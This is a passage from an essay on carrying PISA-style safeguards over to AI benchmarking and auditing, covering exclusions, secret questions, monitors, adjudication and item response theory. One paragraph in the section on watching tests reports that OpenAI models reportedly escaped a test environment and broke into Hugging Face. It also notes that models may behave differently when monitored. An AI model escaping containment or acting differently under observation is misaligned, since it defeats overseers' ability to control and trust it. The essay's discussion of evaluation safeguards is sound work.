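Outsiders can't judge how good the American tests are. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, under two officials there who were already helping to manage CAISI. By November, CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House also wants American AI companies to succeed, so it has an interest in the results.

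The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models for serious risks, and a 2025 code of practice describes how they can comply. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The companies send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to Meta. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it and fine the company. But the code doesn't produce a public ranking, so it gives customers little help in comparing models.

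California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits.

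For now, American companies are hiring auditors voluntarily. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that hires its own auditor can also choose one it expects to be lenient.

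Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI's role in building better AI, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

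Some members of Congress have similar ideas, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of them law yet, that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent organizations.

### Saying what a score covers

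PISA limits exclusions by first defining the students its score is supposed to represent. AI benchmarks rarely define their target population so clearly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, presents a voluntary draft guide that starts with setting an evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks to suit them. The guide covers only tests that software can run and mark.

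A definition would also let testers weight tasks as PISA weights students. Suppose half of a coding benchmark's tasks come from Django, much as in SWE-bench Verified, and a model solves 85% of those and 70% of the others. It scores 77.5%. For a company whose work is only one-tenth Django, the weighted score would be 71.5% (0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 70%).

PISA's 5% limit wouldn't work for AI. If a model scores 80% on the tasks that ran but would have failed the 5% left out, its score is 4 points too high, and leading models are often only a point apart. Keeping the possible error below one point would mean omitting no more than six tasks out of 500. A limit that strict would leave most of the faulty tasks in a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro.

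A better rule would be to remove faulty tasks for every model and count all other missing results as failures in the main score. Testers could report results with a fallback model separately. They could adopt this rule immediately, and some already come close. The main obstacle is that companies publish many of the scores themselves, and the rule would lower some of them.

### Letting an outsider choose the test

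In PISA, an outside contractor draws the sample of schools, so a ministry can't pick the best ones. This part of the safeguard works without changes in AI evaluation, where outsiders already choose the tasks for many evaluations, including those by Epoch AI and the UK institute.

Choosing the model version is harder because outsiders don't have a list of a company's unreleased variants. Once a model is on sale, a tester can buy access through an ordinary account and test what customers get. Before release, the tester has to accept the version the company provides and should later check it against the public one. Repeating 500 tasks on the public version would almost certainly reveal a fall in score from 80% to 70%, enough to catch a substitution as large as Llama 4 Maverick's, but would probably miss a fall to 78%.

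The outsider should choose the test conditions too. The OECD wants students to take PISA under conditions "as similar as possible", so that other factors don't cause differences in scores. AI companies can reasonably object that a model may work badly with software designed for a rival's model. The tester could run every model once in a standard setup and once in the setup its company recommends, then publish both results.

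### Stopping companies from withdrawing bad scores

PISA doesn't let governments withdraw after seeing other countries' data. This rule works because every country takes the test at about the same time. On an AI leaderboard, rivals' scores are already online, so a company would have to commit to publishing its score before testing starts.

Arena publishes results for models that are already public but lets companies withdraw unreleased ones. Forcing companies to publish every private trial would be excessive, because developing a model involves many failed versions. Arena could instead ask a company to say in advance which test is its official entry, and publish the number of trials beside the score. Readers would then know whether the score came from a single variant or the best of 27.

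A leaderboard should also name the companies that refused to take part or withdrew a model, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. PISA would benefit from the same rule.

### Keeping questions secret

Secret questions protect against contamination and make narrow coaching harder. In 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on "blind data" that they haven't seen before. Defense One (2026) reports that it starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, blind data should make the programme more rigorous than conventional public benchmarks. The National Security Agency's classified benchmarks have the same advantage, but the public can't use them to compare models.

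A question may stop being secret once a tester sends it to a company's server, as with FrontierMath's held-out problems. The company's staff could work out the answer, and outsiders will find it hard to verify any promise it makes not to keep the questions.

Suppose a tester has 12,000 secret questions and draws 1,000 at random for each test. A company that kept every question it saw would have about 23% of them after three tests. If its next model answered those correctly and got 60% of the others right, its score would be about 9 points too high. Retiring questions after one use would prevent this, but the supply would last only 12 tests. Testing all the leading models at about the same time would make good use of each set.

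A tester can also run a model on computers that the company doesn't control. This is easy with models that anyone can download, but with other models the company would have to trust the tester with its most valuable property. A government laboratory might be able to arrange that, but a small university group probably couldn't.

PISA compares results across editions by reusing some secret questions, called link items. A benchmark that retired every question couldn't do this, but AI testers can instead keep an old model and give it both editions. PISA doesn't have this option because its students grow older.

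Suppose an old model gets 60% on the first edition and 45% on the second. In the simple statistical model that PISA uses for link items, the second edition is harder by:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.45 / 0.55) = 0.61

A new model that scores 70% on the second edition would have scored about 81% on the first, even though it never saw the first edition's questions.

The method fails if the old model memorized part of the first edition, because the second edition would then look harder than it is and new models would get too much credit. Testers should use several old models, preferably trained before anyone wrote the first edition's questions. They would also have to replace the old models now and then, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can't show how much harder a test has become.

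### Watching the test

For AI, a complete recording of the test is usually better than a visit from a human monitor like PISA's. If the tester runs the test on its own computers, it can save every question, answer and software error.

A recording of the official test doesn't show what happened earlier, such as which runs a company discarded or whether it trained the model on similar questions. Evaluators inside the company might find this out. They could investigate the kind of decision that PISA's monitors don't see, such as the exclusions in Catalonia. Amodei proposes giving these evaluators the kind of access employees have, and says that the companies' September accord with the White House recommended similar steps.

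In PISA, countries nominate the monitors, but the international contractors employ them. A similar arrangement would suit AI auditors. Companies could nominate auditors and pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose among the nominees and decide what they inspect. These auditors would be more independent than those the companies now promise to hire themselves. The arrangement would be harder to set up without a law, because each company would lose some control over who sees its secrets.

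Monitoring AI tests creates problems that schools don't have. Shortly before NIST launched its programme, OpenAI's models reportedly escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers therefore need to watch what the model does as well as how the company runs the test. Models may also behave differently when monitored, so the monitoring should be hard for them to detect.

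### Deciding which scores to trust

PISA uses expert adjudication, while AI leaderboards mostly use simple labels, such as Arena's "preliminary" for some new scores. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes from its scope the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the special problems of testing agents.

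Independent experts could adjudicate AI scores too, and unlike PISA's adjudicators, they could ask for the missing tasks, a second run or a test of the public version. They would need to issue a public warning only if a company refused or the new results didn't settle the matter.

Leaderboard operators should set some limits in advance, because PISA's case-by-case decisions are hard to predict. For example, if missing results might change a model's ranking, they could list it in a separate block, as TIMSS did with some countries in 1995.

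The hard part is deciding who appoints the experts. A leaderboard can appoint its own, but Arena depends on AI companies to provide their models. CAISSI's recent history shows the risk of leaving appointments to one government. A panel appointed by several governments would be less exposed to pressure from any one of them, though it might take longer to agree.

### Publishing the details

Leaderboards could use PISA's method for calculating rank ranges as it is, and Arena already publishes rank ranges. The calculation requires only the scores and their standard errors, so other leaderboards have little reason not to publish them too.

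Question-by-question results are even more useful. Suppose two models score 82% and 80% on the same 500 tasks. Based on those totals alone, the 2-point gap isn't statistically significant. But if the results show that one model beat the other on 15 tasks, lost on five and tied on the rest, the gap is significant, because two equally good models would split those 20 tasks at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

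Testers can publish results without revealing secret questions. PISA's public database shows how students answered each question, but identifies the secret ones only by a code. AI testers could similarly publish whether each model answered each question correctly, identifying secret questions only by number. Arena publishes its ranking software but only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check its method more easily than its scores.

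### What psychometrics can add

Psychometrics is the science of measuring people's abilities with tests. One of its main concerns is validity, or whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. In a review published in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to examine 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models. A secret benchmark can still lack these tests, or measure something other than what its name suggests.

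Item response theory, which PISA uses for its scale, can help with some of these problems. A common version adds a term, *a*, to the simple formula for link items, so that a model of ability θ has:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*a*(*b* − θ)))

As before, *b* is the question's difficulty. The new term, *a*, measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. For example, two models might have abilities half a unit above and half a unit below a question's difficulty. If *a* is 2, the stronger model has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the weaker one 27%. If *a* is 0.5, their chances are 56% and 44%, so the question hardly distinguishes them.

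If weak models do better on a question than strong ones, giving it a negative *a*, the answer key may be wrong. In 2025 Sang Truong and colleagues used statistical warning signs like this to choose which questions from nine benchmarks experts should inspect. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had real problems. PISA can look for the same signs in its field trial, before the main test. AI companies and testers have often found faulty questions only after using them to rank models.

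The formula also shows which questions are worth asking. How much an answer tells the tester about ability is proportional to:

*a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

where *P* is the chance of a right answer. A question that a model gets right half the time gives about 13 times as much information as an equally good one that it gets right 98% of the time.

Shorter tests cost less and use up fewer secret questions. In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues estimated models' scores on all of MMLU from only 100 of its questions, with an average error of about 2 points, which is too large to separate the top few models. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues chose each new question according to the model's earlier results, and got more stable scores on MMLU with one-fiftieth of the questions.

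NIST has tried a related method that also measures how consistently a model answers the same question. NIST's *New Report* describes results for 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty, so testers shouldn't rely on human guesses about difficulty when they match a new set of questions to an old one.

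A question's difficulty is harder to estimate for AI models than for PISA students. PISA has results from thousands of students, while an AI tester may have only a few dozen models, many from the same companies and trained on similar text. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so 22 of them provide less evidence than 22 unrelated ones would. Old questions might also be unexpectedly easy for a new kind of model. Item response theory can make a good test cheaper to run and help to find bad questions, but it can't correct for a company that leaves out its worst results.

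### The OECD's attempt to measure AI

The OECD has also tried to use its experience with PISA to describe what AI can do. It released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. *From PISA to AI* describes nine scales, for abilities such as language, creativity and problem-solving. Each scale has five levels, with the human abilities that are hardest for AI to reproduce at the top. A group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists and other specialists linked existing benchmark results to the levels, and 25 researchers reviewed their work.

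The indicators are easier to understand than most benchmark scores. A reader doesn't need to know what 0.893 on MMLU-Pro means, and two similar models get the same level instead of different ranks. But the indicators aren't yet a PISA for AI, because the OECD didn't give every model a common test. The ratings rely on other people's benchmarks, so they can inherit those benchmarks' missing tasks and leaked questions.

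They also go out of date quickly. The first ratings, which cover systems released by the end of 2024, put language models at level 3 for language but at level 1 for problem-solving, below older rule-based programs. Since the mathematical results of autumn 2026, the problem-solving rating no longer usefully describes the best models. The OECD planned an update for early 2026 and hopes the framework will eventually lead to new, purpose-built tests.

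### Objections to copying PISA

PISA is slow compared with AI development. Seven months passed between the expert review of the 2025 data and the publication of the results. Anthropic released two new versions of Claude Fable 5 in the last six months of 2026. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely writing code to writing most of it at major AI companies within four years, which is also the gap between the 2025 PISA round and the next one. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

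But most of PISA's safeguards don't depend on its timetable. A tester can count missing tasks or publish a rank range on the day testing ends. Much of PISA's delay comes from working with thousands of schools, which a benchmark doesn't have to do. Writing good secret questions and getting experts to agree still take time, so a leaderboard could mark new scores as provisional on launch day, when they get the most attention, and remove the mark after a review. Lawmakers may have more trouble keeping up. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

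Companies can also refuse to take part, just as countries can. India, for example, has stayed out of PISA since 2009. But once a model is on sale, AI testers have more power over a reluctant company than school testers have over a reluctant country, because they can buy access unless the company's terms forbid testing. Large customers could also refuse to buy models that come without independent results. Before release, only the company or a government can provide access to a model, so safety testing at that stage needs either cooperation or a law. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are useful here because they apply whether or not a company signs the code.

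The last, more theoretical objection is that a model isn't a sample from a population, as PISA's students are. But a benchmark's questions can be treated as a sample, and NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is always less certain, because a different set of questions might have suited the model better or worse.

Suppose a model answers 198 questions ten times each and gets 80% right. Its score varies between attempts, and some questions suit it better than others. If the standard deviation is 0.2 within a question and 0.35 between questions, the standard errors are:

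for these 198 questions = √(0.2² / (10 × 198)) = 0.4 percentage points

for all similar questions = √((0.35² + 0.2² / 10) / 198) = 2.5 percentage points

Having models attempt each question more times would reduce the error from variation between attempts almost to zero, but reducing the error from the choice of questions by much would require more questions. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider set of questions it represents.

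Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample, and PISA's questions have the same weakness. PISA samples students at random, but experts choose the questions, starting from a published framework that describes what the test should cover. AI testers can't copy PISA's random sample of schools, but they can write down what their benchmark should cover before they collect questions for it.

The table gives the result for each safeguard.

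| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Nearest AI practice in 2026 | Main obstacle | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared target population, with a limit on omissions | Exclusion | Some companies and testers name the tasks they drop | No complete list of tasks exists | With changes, but the 5% limit doesn't transfer at all |
| An outside body chooses what is tested | Selective participation | Epoch AI and the UK institute choose their own tests | Outsiders can't see all unreleased variants | As it is for tasks, with changes for model versions |
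| No withdrawal after seeing results | Selective disclosure | Arena's rule for public models | Rivals' scores are already online | With changes: companies commit before the test |
| Secret, rotated items with links between editions | Contamination and narrow coaching | AILuminate and NIST's blind data | Company servers receive the questions | With changes: retire used items and link editions through old models |
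| Monitors during testing | Cheating and unequal conditions | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Companies control access | With changes: record every run and inspect earlier decisions |
| Expert adjudication with public warnings | Unreliable scores in the main ranking | Arena's "preliminary" label | No independent body has authority over leaderboards | With changes: repeat doubtful tests first |
| Published item-level data and rank ranges | Small gaps that look meaningful | Arena's rank ranges and partial data | Some questions must stay secret | As it is, with codes in place of secret questions |
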